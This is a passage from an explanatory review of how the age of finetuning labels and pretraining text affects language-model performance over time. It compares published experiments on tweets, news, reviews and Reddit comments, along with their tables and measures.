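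The 2019 tweets have the problem that Luu and colleagues avoid by keeping the test set fixed. In the preprint, Agarwal and Nenkova tried to rule it out on the sentiment task by drawing six samples of Amazon reviews from each period. A model trained on 2001–2003 did not deteriorate on any of the samples, and they concluded that scores on different test sets are comparable. But the check only rules out an unlucky draw, because if reviews as a whole became easier to classify, every sample from the later years would be easier.

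### What happened on the other tasks

On news articles, a fixed model does get worse with time. A RoBERTa model trained on articles from 1987–1989 scored 84.2 on articles from 1990–1992 but 78.2 on those from 2002–2004. A model trained on articles from 1999–2001 scored 86.6 on the same 2002–2004 articles. That is higher than the older model's score on 1990–1992, so the later articles cannot have been much harder, and the drop comes from the age of the training data. The deterioration score is −3.7 and the adaptation score is 5.8, both statistically significant. Part of this might reflect changes in how the newspaper classified its stories, because Business and Financial are separate classes in the dataset and an editor could move a type of story from one to the other without any change in the writing.

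Truecasing scores also fell, but mostly because the later test sets were harder. RoBERTa's score dropped from 97.5 to 94.4 over the whole span, and retraining recovered only 1.2 of the 3.1 points. Models trained on data from different periods differed by at most about 1.2 points on the same test period, while a single model's scores varied by up to three points across test periods.

On sentiment classification, a fixed model's scores rose over time. The RoBERTa model trained on reviews from 2001–2003 scored 69.9 on the next period's reviews and 73.9 on those from 2016–2018. A model trained on reviews from 2013–2015 scored 78.9 on the same 2016–2018 reviews. A company that tracked only its own classifier would have seen improvement and had no reason to retrain, although retraining would have added five points.

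A change in the proportion of negative reviews probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Agarwal and Nenkova report F1 for the negative class, which makes up about a fifth of the data, and that score rises with the class's share even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. For example, a classifier that catches 70 percent of the negative reviews and wrongly flags 7.5 percent of the positive ones has a negative-class F1 of 70 if a fifth of the reviews are negative and nearly 73 if a quarter are. But its macro-F1 rises by less than one point, while RoBERTa's rose from 81.0 to 84.7. It seems more likely that the reviews themselves became easier to classify, as Huang and Paul suspected of Yelp.

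### How much pretraining protects

Older research had found that word-counting classifiers clearly got worse over time, and Agarwal and Nenkova suspected that pretraining explained why their own results differed. To check, they trained a BiLSTM, a small neural network, with random word representations instead of pretrained GloVe ones, so that it learned about words only from the labelled examples.

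The random model deteriorated significantly on three of the four tasks. On names in tweets, the version trained on 2014 data scored 21.8 on 2015 tweets and 10.1 on 2019 tweets, while the version trained on 2018 data scored 23.9 on the same 2019 test. On news articles, the random model fell from 59.7 to 48.0, while retraining gave 68.6. The truecasing score fell from 89.0 to 86.0. The sentiment score fell from 41.6 to 37.7, but the deterioration score of −0.2 was not significant. The comparison with GloVe is the cleanest evidence for the protective effect, because the network is the same and essentially only the word representations differ. GloVe changes the deterioration score from −6.6 to −1.3 for names and from −5.7 to −2.7 for news.

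Correlations in the preprint suggest why. The share of names in the test tweets that also occur in the training tweets shrinks as the years move apart. That share correlates at 0.94 with the random model's score but at only 0.12 with RoBERTa's. A model trained only on 2,000 tweets can recognise a name only if it appeared in them, whereas a pretrained model can use the context. For Amazon reviews, the overlap in words hardly changed with time, but the share of test reviews from product categories present in the training data fell as the gap grew. That share correlates at 0.85 with the random model's score and at 0.41 with RoBERTa's. Each correlation is based on only fifteen scores.

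Better pretraining does not always protect a model better against aging. Adaptation scores mostly shrink as the representations get stronger, falling from 10.3 with GloVe to 2.5 with RoBERTa on sentiment, and from 7.9 to 5.8 on news. But on news, BERT and RoBERTa started higher than GloVe and lost more with age, with deterioration scores of −4.6 and −3.7, compared with −2.7 for GloVe. RoBERTa still did best in every period for which Agarwal and Nenkova report news scores.

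They also compared versions of BERT and RoBERTa with 65 million to 355 million parameters, and found that larger models generally deteriorate less and gain less from retraining. They suggest that a smaller model memorises less in pretraining and so depends more on its labelled data. The pattern holds on news articles, where the smaller RoBERTa has a deterioration score of −4.2 and an adaptation score of 7.8, against −3.7 and 5.8 for the larger one. On truecasing, size makes almost no difference. On sentiment, the smaller models improve slightly more with age (2.8 against 2.5 for RoBERTa), though they also gain more from retraining. On names, BERT's deterioration score rises from −0.4 to 2.7 with size, but the 2019 tweets distort these scores, and strong models benefit most from those tweets. The evidence on size is therefore rather limited, and most of it comes from one task.

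Switching to a better pretrained model can help as much as newer labels. On the 2019 tweets, a GloVe model trained on 2014 labels scored 54.1. Training it on 2018 labels raised the score to 63.0, while keeping the 2014 labels and switching to RoBERTa raised it to 77.8. On news articles, recent labels raised GloVe's score from 68.4 to 78.1, about the same as RoBERTa's 78.2 with the oldest labels. But on sentiment, GloVe and ELMo together scored 69.1 with recent labels, while BERT scored only 65.9 with the oldest. The stronger models are also larger, have a different architecture and were pretrained on more recent text, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of that text's date.

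### Why political tweets look so different

Luu and colleagues' political classifier lost about 30 points over five years. Among the pretrained models Agarwal and Nenkova tested, only GloVe lost nearly that much, and only on sentiment. The difference is due partly to measurement and partly to the choice of tasks.

The two measurements are related by simple arithmetic:

S(old→new) − S(old→old) = [S(old→new) − S(new→new)] + [S(new→new) − S(old→old)]

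The left side is the change in a fixed model's score. The first bracket is the loss from training on the wrong period. The second is the difference in score between two models, each tested on the period it was trained on, which shows roughly how much harder or easier the newer test is. The GPT-2 classifier that Luu and colleagues finetuned on 2015 tweets scored 91.4 on the 2015 test and 48.4 on the 2020 test, a drop of 43.0 points. Of that drop, 29.6 points are the loss from old labels described earlier. The other 13.4 are there because even a model finetuned on 2020 labels scored only 78.0 on the 2020 test.

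Their published scores allow the same division for all eight tasks. In the last column, a positive number means the matched score was lower in the newest period than in the oldest.

| Task | Fall of the model trained on the oldest period | Loss against a model from the newest period | Fall in the matched score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party, from a tweet | 43.0 | 29.6 | 13.4 |
| News publisher | 41.7 | 35.8 | 5.9 |
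| Type of a scientific term | 10.7 | 15.3 | −4.6 |
| News summary (ROUGE-L) | 7.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| AI conference | 7.0 | 13.0 | −6.0 |
| Type of a name in a tweet | 5.4 | 5.7 | −0.3 |
| News framing | 1.0 | 7.4 | −6.4 |
| Yelp rating | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

News framing fits the pattern that Agarwal and Nenkova describe. A fixed classifier loses one point between 2009–2010 and 2015–2016, which would probably go unnoticed, but a retrained one scores more than seven points higher. In summarization, by contrast, the old model drops by 7.4 points, and retraining recovers only 2.8 of them.

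The name-typing task uses the same Twitter corpus as Agarwal and Nenkova's name task, which makes it the closest link between the studies. Yet the fixed-model results move in opposite directions. GPT-2 fell from 74.3 on 2014 tweets to 68.9 on 2019 tweets, while RoBERTa rose from 67.5 on 2015 tweets to 77.8 on 2019 tweets. GPT-2 only had to classify a name already marked in the tweet, whereas RoBERTa also had to find it. Missing annotations would hurt a model much more if it had to find names, which again points to the corrections in 2019. The gains from newer labels agree much better. On the 2019 tweets, GPT-2 scored 5.7 points higher with labels from 2019 than with labels from 2014. With labels from 2018 instead of 2014, GloVe gained 8.9 points and RoBERTa gained 2.2.

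The two summary scores also use different units. The TD score is a rate, close to points per year. Agarwal and Nenkova's adaptation score is an average over all the pairs in the triangle, and in those pairs the newer model's labels are on average two periods more recent than the oldest model's. RoBERTa's 1.4 on names is therefore about 0.7 points a year, close to the TD of 0.96 for typing names. For news articles, 5.8 points over two three-year periods is about one point a year. For Amazon reviews the rate is 0.4, against a TD of 0.26 for Yelp. Converted the other way, a TD of 7.72 on political tweets would correspond to an adaptation score of around 15 on yearly data.

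Another difference is that Agarwal and Nenkova never test a model on data from the period it was trained on. Their deterioration score starts from the first period after training, so it leaves out any loss between the training period and that one. Their adaptation score compares an old model with one whose labels are at least one period out of date. Both choices match what a company could do in practice, but they make the effect of time look smaller than in a study where the best model has labels from the target period.

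The rest of the gap comes from the tasks. Converted to the same units, the two studies roughly agree on names and reviews. Luu and colleagues' results differ because they include party and publisher classification, and Agarwal and Nenkova have no similar task. Party classification would have met Agarwal and Nenkova's requirement that labels stay fixed, but the clues to an author's party, such as complaints about the president, go out of date quickly. An Amazon reviewer who calls a product useless means the same in 2018 as in 2003.

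*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* supports this division of tasks. In its tests on social media posts, losses were largest for hate speech and absent for sentiment. These losses are also adaptation gains, because each comparison tests two models on the same tweets, one trained only on older data and the other on the same number of examples from both periods. They probably understate the gain from training entirely on labeled data from the test period, because only about a third of the examples in the mixed training sets can come from that period for hate speech, and only about a sixth for sentiment. Part of the hate speech gain comes from label proportions. The average relative gain over ten models was 5.2 percent, but it fell to 3.1 percent when the mixed training sets had the same share of hateful tweets as the older data.

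### Designing a fair test

Agarwal and Nenkova recommend training and testing on several periods, because anything unusual about a single test year would determine the result. The 2019 tweets are a good example, though testing every combination of training and test periods reveals such a problem without removing it. They also advise trying more than one representation and reporting the dates of all data, including pretraining text. Each period should supply the same number of training examples, so that the effect of having more data is not mistaken for the effect of its date.

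Their least obvious recommendation is to avoid taking the development set from the test year, as many studies do. Researchers use this set to decide when to stop training and which version of a model to keep. In a real deployment, examples from the test year would not yet exist, and using them also inflates the gain from newer labels. Agarwal and Nenkova measured this inflation with the GloVe and ELMo model. On the 2019 tweets, moving from the oldest to the newest training year gained 6.7 points when the development set came from the test year and 5.6 when it came from the training year. On Amazon reviews, the gains were 16.7 and 11.8. Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro took their 500-tweet development set from 2019, so they may somewhat overestimate the gain from recent labels on that year's tweets.

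## Does old pretraining data still hurt after finetuning?

Old pretraining data still hurts after finetuning, but much less than old labels do, and on some tasks the effect is too small to measure. The experiments discussed so far kept the pretrained model the same and varied the age of the labels. To measure the effect of old pretraining data alone, researchers have to keep the labels the same and vary the age of the pretraining text. This is expensive because every date needs its own pretrained model. Much of the evidence therefore comes from testing how well models predict new text without finetuning.

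### Predicting text from after the training period

Lazaridou and colleagues made the first large measurement in 2021. They trained models from scratch on three collections: a public news crawl, a much larger news collection reaching back to 1969, and abstracts of scientific papers. For each collection, they trained one model only on text from before October 2017 and a control model on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. Both models then predicted 24,000 held-out documents from those two years, 1,000 per month.

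The older model had a higher perplexity than the control on all three collections: 22.45 against 21.11 on the public news crawl, 23.07 against 21.38 on the abstracts, and 21.33 against 18.38 on the larger news collection. These are increases of 6, 8 and 16 percent, and the difference grew over the two test years. Nobody could have used the control in January 2018, because its training text included articles from the following two years. Even a model retrained every month would therefore not have recovered the whole difference.

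The older model did worst on names and numbers, and it fell behind faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle articles. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words, such as "Novichok", that were new in the test years or at least five times as frequent as before. The older model's perplexity on these words was about 110, five times its overall figure. Perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document. It was only 76 the second time if the first occurrence was still in the text the model could process at once, where the model could copy it.

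Increasing the model's size did not help with the gap. A version with 448 million parameters, 60 percent more than the original, had 5.5 percent lower perplexity, but it fell behind at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the smaller model's. By late 2019, the smaller control model was more accurate than the larger model trained on older data.

Lazaridou and colleagues ran two further tests with finetuned models. In the first, they pretrained eight models on news up to successive years from 2012 to 2019, finetuned them all on questions about who held government posts in 2011, and asked who held such posts in 2019. Accuracy fell substantially as the pretraining text got older. The 2011 answers could teach the models the format of the task, but not who was in office eight years later. In the second, they finetuned models to answer questions about a supplied news article. Models pretrained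 on text up to the end of 2008 and up to the end of 2009 both scored an F1 of 0.47 (out of 1) on questions from 2009. The article contained the answer, so the models needed no recent knowledge. But a one-year gap is short and might not have hurt on other tasks either.

### Comparing models that already exist

To avoid the expense of pretraining, Agarwal and Nenkova used existing models whose pretraining text came from different periods. GloVe and ELMo were built from text that predates the tweets in the study's name-finding task and the Amazon reviews of 2016 to 2018. The pretraining text of BERT and RoBERTa overlaps in time with all of the study's datasets. If an old pretraining corpus did much harm, GloVe and ELMo should have deteriorated more on those tweets and reviews.

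Agarwal and Nenkova concluded that the pretraining period matters less than the task, the amount of pretraining data and the architecture. On tweets, neither GloVe nor ELMo deteriorated significantly. On reviews, GloVe's deterioration score was +0.8 over all test periods and +1.0 on 2016–2018 alone. With ELMo added, the scores were +2.6 and +3.1, so performance kept improving in 2016–2018, which the pretraining text did not cover. BERT and RoBERTa, however, lost several points on *New York Times* articles from years that their pretraining text did cover.

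This is weak evidence about the pretraining gap. The reviews probably got easier to classify over time, which could hide a moderate loss. The newspaper result shows that old labels hurt a classifier even when it was pretrained on text from the right years, but not what happens when the labels are recent and the pretraining text is old. The four representations also differ in size and architecture, which affect scores far more than a few years could, and Agarwal and Nenkova had only a publication date for several of the corpora. They wrote that a clean experiment would pretrain the same model on corpora from different periods.

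### Four snapshots of the web

Longpre and colleagues tested this by rebuilding C4, a filtered collection of English web pages, in four versions containing only pages crawled by the end of 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022. They pretrained two models on each version, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 20 million, for the same number of training steps. They then finetuned and tested every model on five of the tasks from Luu and colleagues, using every pairing of training and test periods.

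To measure the pretraining gap, they adapted the TD score:

D(p→e) = −(S(p→f→e) − S(p₀→f→e)) × sign(p − e)

Here S(p→f→e) is the score of a model pretrained on snapshot p, finetuned on period f and tested on period e. The snapshot p₀ is from the test year, or is the nearest available snapshot if that year has none. Both terms use the same finetuning period f, so the difference between them reflects only the pretraining text. The rest of the calculation is the same as for the finetuning gap. The table gives the results in points per year.

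| Task | Finetuning gap, 1.5 billion parameters | Pretraining gap, 1.5 billion | Pretraining gap, 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| News publisher | 5.63 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| News summary (ROUGE-L) | 2.91 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| Party, from a tweet | 4.93 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Type of a name in a tweet | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| AI conference | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Mean | 2.84 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

For the larger model, each year between pretraining and test data lowers performance about a seventh as much as each year between finetuning and test data. This effect of the pretraining gap is statistically greater than zero on all five tasks. Longpre and colleagues conclude that even substantial finetuning does not overcome the mismatch.

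The published average of 0.41 covers models finetuned on labels from every period, not only the test period. For someone who already has recent labels, the models finetuned on labels from the test period matter most. The next table gives the published scores for the larger model finetuned that way.

| Test data | Pretrained up to 2013 | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News publisher, 2009–2010 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 92.9 | 90.5 |
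| News publisher, 2015–2016 | 87.6 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 86.1 |
| News summary, 2009–2010 | 33.3 | 31.9 | 31.8 | 30.7 |
| News summary, 2015–2016 | 25.7 | 26.1 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| Party, 2021 tweets | 91.9 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Type of a name, 2019 tweets | 87.9 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 87.9 |

Only the 2013 pretraining snapshot lowered scores on the 2021 political tweets, by about two points. The 2016 snapshot, five years older than the tweets, did as well as the 2022 one. The age of the pretraining text had no visible effect on classifying names by type.

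With pretraining text up to 2013 and labels from 2014–2015, the model classified 66.4 percent of the 2021 political tweets correctly. Replacing only the pretraining text with the 2022 snapshot raised this to 68.8 percent. Replacing only the labels with ones from 2020–2021 raised it to 91.9 percent, and replacing both raised it to 93.8 percent. So newer pretraining text added about two points whether the labels were old or new, and newer labels added about 25 points with either pretraining text. As Longpre and colleagues say, finetuning on recent labels does not remove the accuracy loss from old pretraining text, but on this task the remaining loss is small.

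In the news tasks, the pretraining text is mostly newer than the test data. The test articles date from 2009 to 2016, so the pretraining text is older in only 2 of the 16 pairings of snapshot and test period. These two tasks have the highest pretraining scores, and without them the average falls from 0.41 to about 0.25 points a year. A company that deploys a model on future text has the opposite mismatch. Longpre and colleagues found that across all five tasks, performance fell more steeply when the test data was newer than the pretraining text than when it was older. Either mismatch can distort comparisons between models, because a model can look worse than it is on a benchmark that is older or newer than its pretraining text.

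This is a much stronger test than the comparison of existing models, because only the pretraining snapshot changes, while the architecture, size and finetuning data stay the same. But each snapshot was used for only one pretraining run at each size, so all the larger model's scores in the grid come from four pretrained models. If one of them turned out badly, its scores would be affected in every test year. This may have happened on the publisher task, where, with the 2019 snapshot, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 84.8 on 2015–2016 articles and the 20-million-parameter model scored 87.7.

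The effect of model size is also uncertain. Longpre and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to dates because small ones lack the capacity to use subtle temporal cues. On the publisher task, however, the larger model's disadvantage comes mainly from the 2019 and 2022 snapshots, where the small model often scored higher. Unstable finetuning could produce that pattern too. On political tweets, the small model had the higher pretraining TD, though the correlation was weak. Lazaridou and colleagues found that size had no effect on how fast perplexity worsened, but their models differed in size by only 60 percent, compared with a factor of 75 in Longpre and colleagues' study.

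The conference task may not be independent evidence, because the tables seem to mix up its scores with those for classifying names in tweets by type. Luu and colleagues' conference papers date from 2009 to 2020, but Longpre and colleagues report scores for 2014 to 2019, the same years as the tweet task. For the larger model, most scores on the two tasks are within two points of each other, with the same dips in 2017 and 2019. Such a mix-up would hardly change the average.

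Longpre and colleagues also found that newer web text scored lower on their measure of quality and contained more non-ASCII characters. A model pretrained on the 2022 snapshot may do worse on old news partly for that reason. A page crawled in 2016 may also have been written years earlier, so the snapshots are closer together in time than their crawl dates suggest. Luu and colleagues had already shown that the five tasks are sensitive to dates, but the correct labels for these tasks don't change over time, so the experiment doesn't test whether finetuning helps with questions whose answers have changed.

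### One model for every year

Thomas and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the pretraining gap in finer steps. They used three filtered web corpora, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, which begin in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. For each year of each corpus, they pretrained a separate 411-million-parameter model on about 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then measured its loss on text from every year.

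Some years are harder to predict than others, so they subtracted the loss of a model pretrained on the test year itself:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

L(s, t) is the loss of a model pretrained on text from year s and tested on text from year t. If, hypothetically, the 2015 model had a loss of 3.2 on 2020 text and the 2020 model had a loss of 3.0, the excess loss would be 0.2, which means a perplexity about 22 percent higher. Subtracting the 2020 model's loss serves the same purpose as Luu and colleagues' comparison with a model finetuned on the test period.

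In all three corpora, excess loss was lowest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the gap between years widened. It was also higher when a model pretrained on old text predicted newer text than when a model pretrained on new text predicted older text. One likely reason is that web crawls pick up old pages, so a crawl from 2020 can include articles from 2015.

The smooth growth is good evidence that even a short pretraining gap matters, and that evidence no longer depends on only four snapshots. But part of the growth could come from changes in the crawl, such as its wider coverage from 2017. Pretraining on a single year is also an extreme case, since the models people use are usually pretrained on older text too. Thomas and colleagues compared models pretrained on all FineWeb text up to a date with models pretrained on only the last five years of it. The models with the shorter window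 usually predicted the next year's web text and biomedical abstracts better, but there was no clear difference for arXiv papers.

Excess loss measures how well a model predicts text, and this experiment did not finetune the models on any task. A higher loss on names and news events may not affect a classifier that detects complaints about a product. The results therefore agree with Longpre and colleagues on the direction and asymmetry of the effect, but they don't show how many points of task accuracy a model loses.

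### Models built to stop at a given date

Researchers in finance have pretrained series of models with strict data cutoffs so that they can test trading strategies on past data. A model that has read about later events could give a strategy an unfair advantage, which they call look-ahead bias. Testing several models from such a series on the same task also provides evidence on the pretraining gap.

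*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv et al., 2025) introduces ChronoBERT, a series of models with training cutoffs at the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. After finetuning on GLUE, a set of eight tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the 1999 model averaged 84.71 and the 2024 model 85.54, a difference of less than one point. Even this difference may not be due to dates, because each model continued training from the previous one, so the 2024 model had trained on more text, including web pages that the earliest models lacked. The original BERT, from 2018, scored 84.52. GLUE mostly tests grammar, paraphrase and inference, where old pretraining text would probably do the least harm.

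The stock-market test by He and colleagues is more informative, because news changes quickly. They used each model to turn company headlines into lists of numbers, then fitted a regression to predict the next day's return from those numbers, refitting it every month. A strategy that bought the stocks with the highest predicted returns and bet against those with the lowest performed similarly whichever year's model they used. With models available at the time, the strategy's Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility) was 4.80, against 4.90 with the much larger Llama 3.1, and the difference was not significant. They suggest that a prediction model fitted on top can compensate for weaker language understanding. The test resembles finetuning on recent labels, since the regression always includes the latest months of returns, but the language model itself doesn't change.

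Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, reached a similar result with models of up to 4 billion parameters. Portfolios based on their dated models performed close to those based on models with no date limit. But they saved each year's model from a single training run on web data in chronological order, so later models also had more training, and comparing years would mix the effect of date with the effect of training quantity. *DatedGPT* (2026) avoids this by training twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and about 100 billion tokens each. However, each model's instruction-tuning data comes from its own year, so the pretraining gap and the finetuning gap change together.

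Stable scores on general benchmarks are not enough to show that pretraining dates are harmless. In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and their average scores on five benchmarks all lay between 48.4 and 49.0. But on three of the five benchmarks the models scored within two points of random guessing, and on another all twelve scored exactly 63.46. Such scores would probably stay flat however the language changed. The models did differ in perplexity on words tied to particular years, such as "COVID-19" and the names of newly elected leaders.

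The closest test of a finetuned model by date is in *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (Brini, 2026). On earnings calls, company executives answer analysts' questions, and Brini trained models to find the right answer to each question among passages from the calls. He pretrained a model for each yearly cutoff from 2010 to 2024 on calls up to that date, finetuned it on question-answer pairs from the same calls, and tested it quarter by quarter on held-out calls.

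The result depends on how the models were trained. In one series, each year's model was the previous year's model trained further on the new year's calls. A model trained on calls from the test year found answers better than the model available at the time. To check whether longer training alone could explain this, Brini gave the older model the same amount of extra training on calls it had already seen, which produced no such gain. In the other series, each model was trained from scratch on 1.2 billion tokens, and newer models showed no net gain. This may be because the fixed budget covered less than half of the available text by 2024. The newer models in both series also had newer question-answer pairs, so the pairs alone do not explain the gain in the continued series. Later text did not improve stock return forecasts in either series.

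## Does continued pretraining on recent unlabelled text close the gap?

Continued pretraining on recent unlabelled text closes little of the gap on most tasks, and a good part of its gain comes from the subject of the text, regardless of date. The small effect is expected, because in experiments by Longpre and colleagues, a year's gap between pretraining and test data lowered scores about a seventh as much as a year's gap between finetuning and test data. The method is still attractive because it needs no new labels.

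### How the method works

Researchers first used continued pretraining for gaps in subject matter. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) took language models pretrained on general text, continued pretraining them on text from a single field, and then finetuned them on tasks from that field. The paper tested biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and reviews, and scores rose with both many and few labelled examples. For a time gap, one chooses the text by date instead.

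Suppose someone has tweets from 2015 labelled by party and wants to classify tweets from 2020. They gather a few million unlabelled tweets from 2020 and continue pretraining the model on them. They then finetune the updated model on the labelled 2015 tweets, as usual, and test it on 2020 tweets.

Luu and colleagues continued pretraining GPT-2 on unlabelled text in each of their four domains. The text included 12 million tweets from 2015 to 2020, 9 million news articles and 650,000 scientific documents. Each run lasted 10,000 steps of 32 passages of up to 1,024 tokens, or at most about 330 million tokens in total. For every task, they updated one model on text from the earliest period and another on text from the latest, and kept the original GPT-2 for comparison. They finetuned all three on the oldest labels and, separately, on the newest. The model updated on old text is a control that separates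 the effect of the text's subject from the effect of its date.

### Old labels and recent text on eight tasks

All scores in the table are for the newest test period. "Old text" and "recent text" are the unlabelled text that Luu and colleagues used for continued pretraining. Where a column heading includes neither term, they finetuned the original GPT-2.

| Task | Old labels | Old labels, old text | Old labels, recent text | Target-period labels | Target-period labels, recent text |
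|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party, from a tweet | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.8 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| News publisher | 52.4 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 88.2 | 91.1 |
| Type of a scientific term | 57.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 72.5 | 76.0 |
| AI conference | 72.0 | 68.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 79.4 |
| News framing | 26.0 | 31.8 | 30.0 | 33.4 | 41.9 |
| Type of a name in a tweet | 68.9 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| Yelp rating | 58.3 | 60.1 | 62.3 | 58.3 | 62.3 |
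| News summary (ROUGE-L) | 29.0 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 31.8 | 31.6 |

On political tweets, continued pretraining on recent text raised the score from 48.4 to 50.8. This gain of 2.4 points, compared with 29.6 from target-period finetuning, leaves the classifier about as accurate as a coin toss. The date of the text made some difference, since continued pretraining on 2015 tweets lowered the score slightly. On the publisher task, recent text recovered 1.1 of 35.8 points, and old text recovered slightly more.

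Continued pretraining raises scores far more on scientific terms, where a model labels a term in an abstract as, for example, a method or a metric, but almost none of the gain comes from the text being recent. With labels from 1980 to 1999, GPT-2 scored 57.2 on abstracts from 2010 to 2016. Continued pretraining on recent scientific text raised this to 66.8, more than 60 percent of the way to the 72.5 that target-period labels give on their own. Scientific text from 1980 to 1999, which contains none of the terms that computer scientists coined after 2010, raised it to 66.4. So only 0.4 of the 9.6 points depend on the date, and the rest must come from GPT-2 being better adapted to scientific writing in general. Without the comparison with older text, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of recency.

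Across the six classification tasks other than AI conferences, continued pretraining on old text added an average of 3.0 points to a model with old labels. Using recent text instead added another 0.5. Replacing the old labels with target-period ones, without continued pretraining, added 15.6.

Continued pretraining also helps models trained on labels from the target period, so it can widen the gap between them and models trained on older labels. On news framing, the gap is 7.4 points without continued pretraining and 11.9 points when both models receive it.

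The AI conference task is an exception. A model with labels from 2009 to 2011 and text from 2018 to 2020 scored 86.0, a point higher than a model with target-period labels alone. If recent text caused that gain, it should also help the model with target-period labels, but it lowered that model's score from 85.0 to 79.4. Old text lowered it to 65.2, and none of the other seven tasks showed a comparable loss. Luu and colleagues don't comment on these swings, which look more like unstable training than an effect of dates. Yelp ratings are the only other task on which old labels with recent text did as well as target-period labels alone, and the age of the labels made no difference on that task to begin with.

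The news and science results are also a limited test of whether recent text closes a pretraining gap. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so its pretraining text probably already covered the years of the newest news articles (2015–2016) and abstracts (2010–2016), leaving little gap to close. The tweets from 2019 and 2020 are a better test, and on them recent text added 0.0 and 2.4 points.

Continued pretraining on recent text did improve the models' predictions of the text itself. When Luu and colleagues continued pretraining on text from each period, perplexity rose as the time gap to the test text widened, fastest on Twitter and slowest on restaurant reviews.

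### A month of Reddit comments

Luu and colleagues say their result confirms an earlier one by Röttger and Pierrehumbert, whose Reddit study isolates the effect of the date more tightly. The task in that study is to decide which of five political forums a comment comes from. Four of the forums were for supporters of Donald Trump, conservatives, libertarians and the far left, and users of the fifth tend to be liberal. The data run from March 2017 to February 2020, and every month has the same number of comments from each forum. Changes in label proportions therefore can't affect the scores, and random guessing gives a macro-F1 of 20.

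The unlabelled comments come from two news forums whose rules forbid overtly partisan posts. Röttger and Pierrehumbert updated BERT with one pass over a million of these comments, then finetuned it with three passes over the labelled ones.

Training on Reddit comments of any date greatly improved BERT's predictions. Its perplexity on political comments fell from 19.54 to 8.36 after training on a million news comments drawn from all 36 months, which served as the control. Training on a million comments from the test month alone lowered perplexity by a further 1.03 percent on average, to roughly 8.27. The gain was small, but the best model for each monthly test set was always the one trained on that month's news comments. Models trained on the wrong month did worse than the control, especially when the test comments were later than the training comments. The April 2017 model's perplexity was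 5.7 percent above the control's on comments from December 2019, while the December 2019 model's was only 2.0 percent above it on comments from April 2017.

None of this carried over to the classification task. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over the 36 monthly test sets.

| Unlabelled text for continued pretraining | 2,000 labels, all months | 2,000 labels, test month | 20,000 labels, all months | 20,000 labels, test month |
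|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.95 | 37.59 | 43.21 | 45.41 |
| News comments from all months | 39.11 | 40.19 | 43.84 | 46.02 |
| News comments from the test month | 39.01 | 40.38 | 43.81 | 46.12 |

Continued pretraining on unlabelled news comments of any date added about 3 points with 2,000 labels but only about 0.6 with 20,000, so it helps most when there are few labels. Even then, the date of the text hardly matters, since choosing news comments from the test month changed the score by between −0.10 and +0.19 points. Choosing labelled comments from the test month added between 1.1 and 2.3 points.

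The control model's million comments included about 28,000 from the test month, so the experiment measures the benefit of concentrating on one month. A company is more likely to face the harm of having only old text, which the experiment doesn't measure. Röttger and Pierrehumbert tested models updated on old months, but measured only perplexity. Agarwal and Nenkova point out that BERT's pretraining text also overlaps in time with the Reddit data, which leaves less for the update to add.

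### Why better word prediction need not help

Continued pretraining raises P(X), the probability that the model assigns to the text, whereas a classifier needs P(Y|X). Bayes' rule connects them:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X)

A classifier can tell two labels apart only if P(X|Y) differs between them, and training on unlabelled text can raise P(X) without changing that difference.

Suppose the name "Kavanaugh" appears in 1.3 percent of the comments in each of the five equally common forums. A comment containing the name then has a 20 percent chance of coming from each forum, so the name doesn't help a classifier identify the forum. If an update raises the model's estimated probability of the name from one in a million to one in a hundred, the model's perplexity on that word falls greatly, but the classifier does not become more accurate.

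Röttger and Pierrehumbert found something close to this when they looked at which hidden words the month-matched models predicted better than the control did. Proper nouns made up under 5 percent of the hidden words but accounted for 37 percent of the improvement. Most of that came from a few names in the news, such as "2019-nCoV", an early name for the coronavirus, and "Tide pods", the subject of a 2018 meme about eating detergent. Of the tenth of proper-noun tokens that improved most, two thirds appeared in more than one forum in their month. The other third appeared in a single forum and could in principle have identified it, but each occurred on average in only 1.28 of that month's 5,000 comments. Even if those words had let the model classify every comment containing them correctly, this would have affected about 1 percent of the test comments.

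The forums differed in how their users talked about an event. Users of two of them, for example, reacted in opposite ways to Rex Tillerson's dismissal. Comments from news forums that ban partisan posts contain few such reactions. Röttger and Pierrehumbert expect the method to work better when an event matters to only one class. For instance, regional news in the unlabelled text should help a classifier that separates comments from different regional news sites. They also expect the method to help more over decades, when the language itself drifts, than over the three years they studied.

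### Very little text, and an extra finetuning step

Agarwal and Nenkova tried the method with much less text. They continued pretraining on data from a later period, without its labels, and then finetuned on the oldest labels. They report that this caused a drastic drop in performance, but give no figures. They suspected they had too little text for stable training, which seems likely, since their Twitter data has only 2,000 tweets a year and Röttger and Pierrehumbert used a million comments a month.

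They then tried a version with an added step, in which they finetuned the model on the old labels, continued pretraining on the new text, and finetuned on the old labels again. The table compares the adaptation scores with those from new human labels. An asterisk marks scores that differ significantly from zero.

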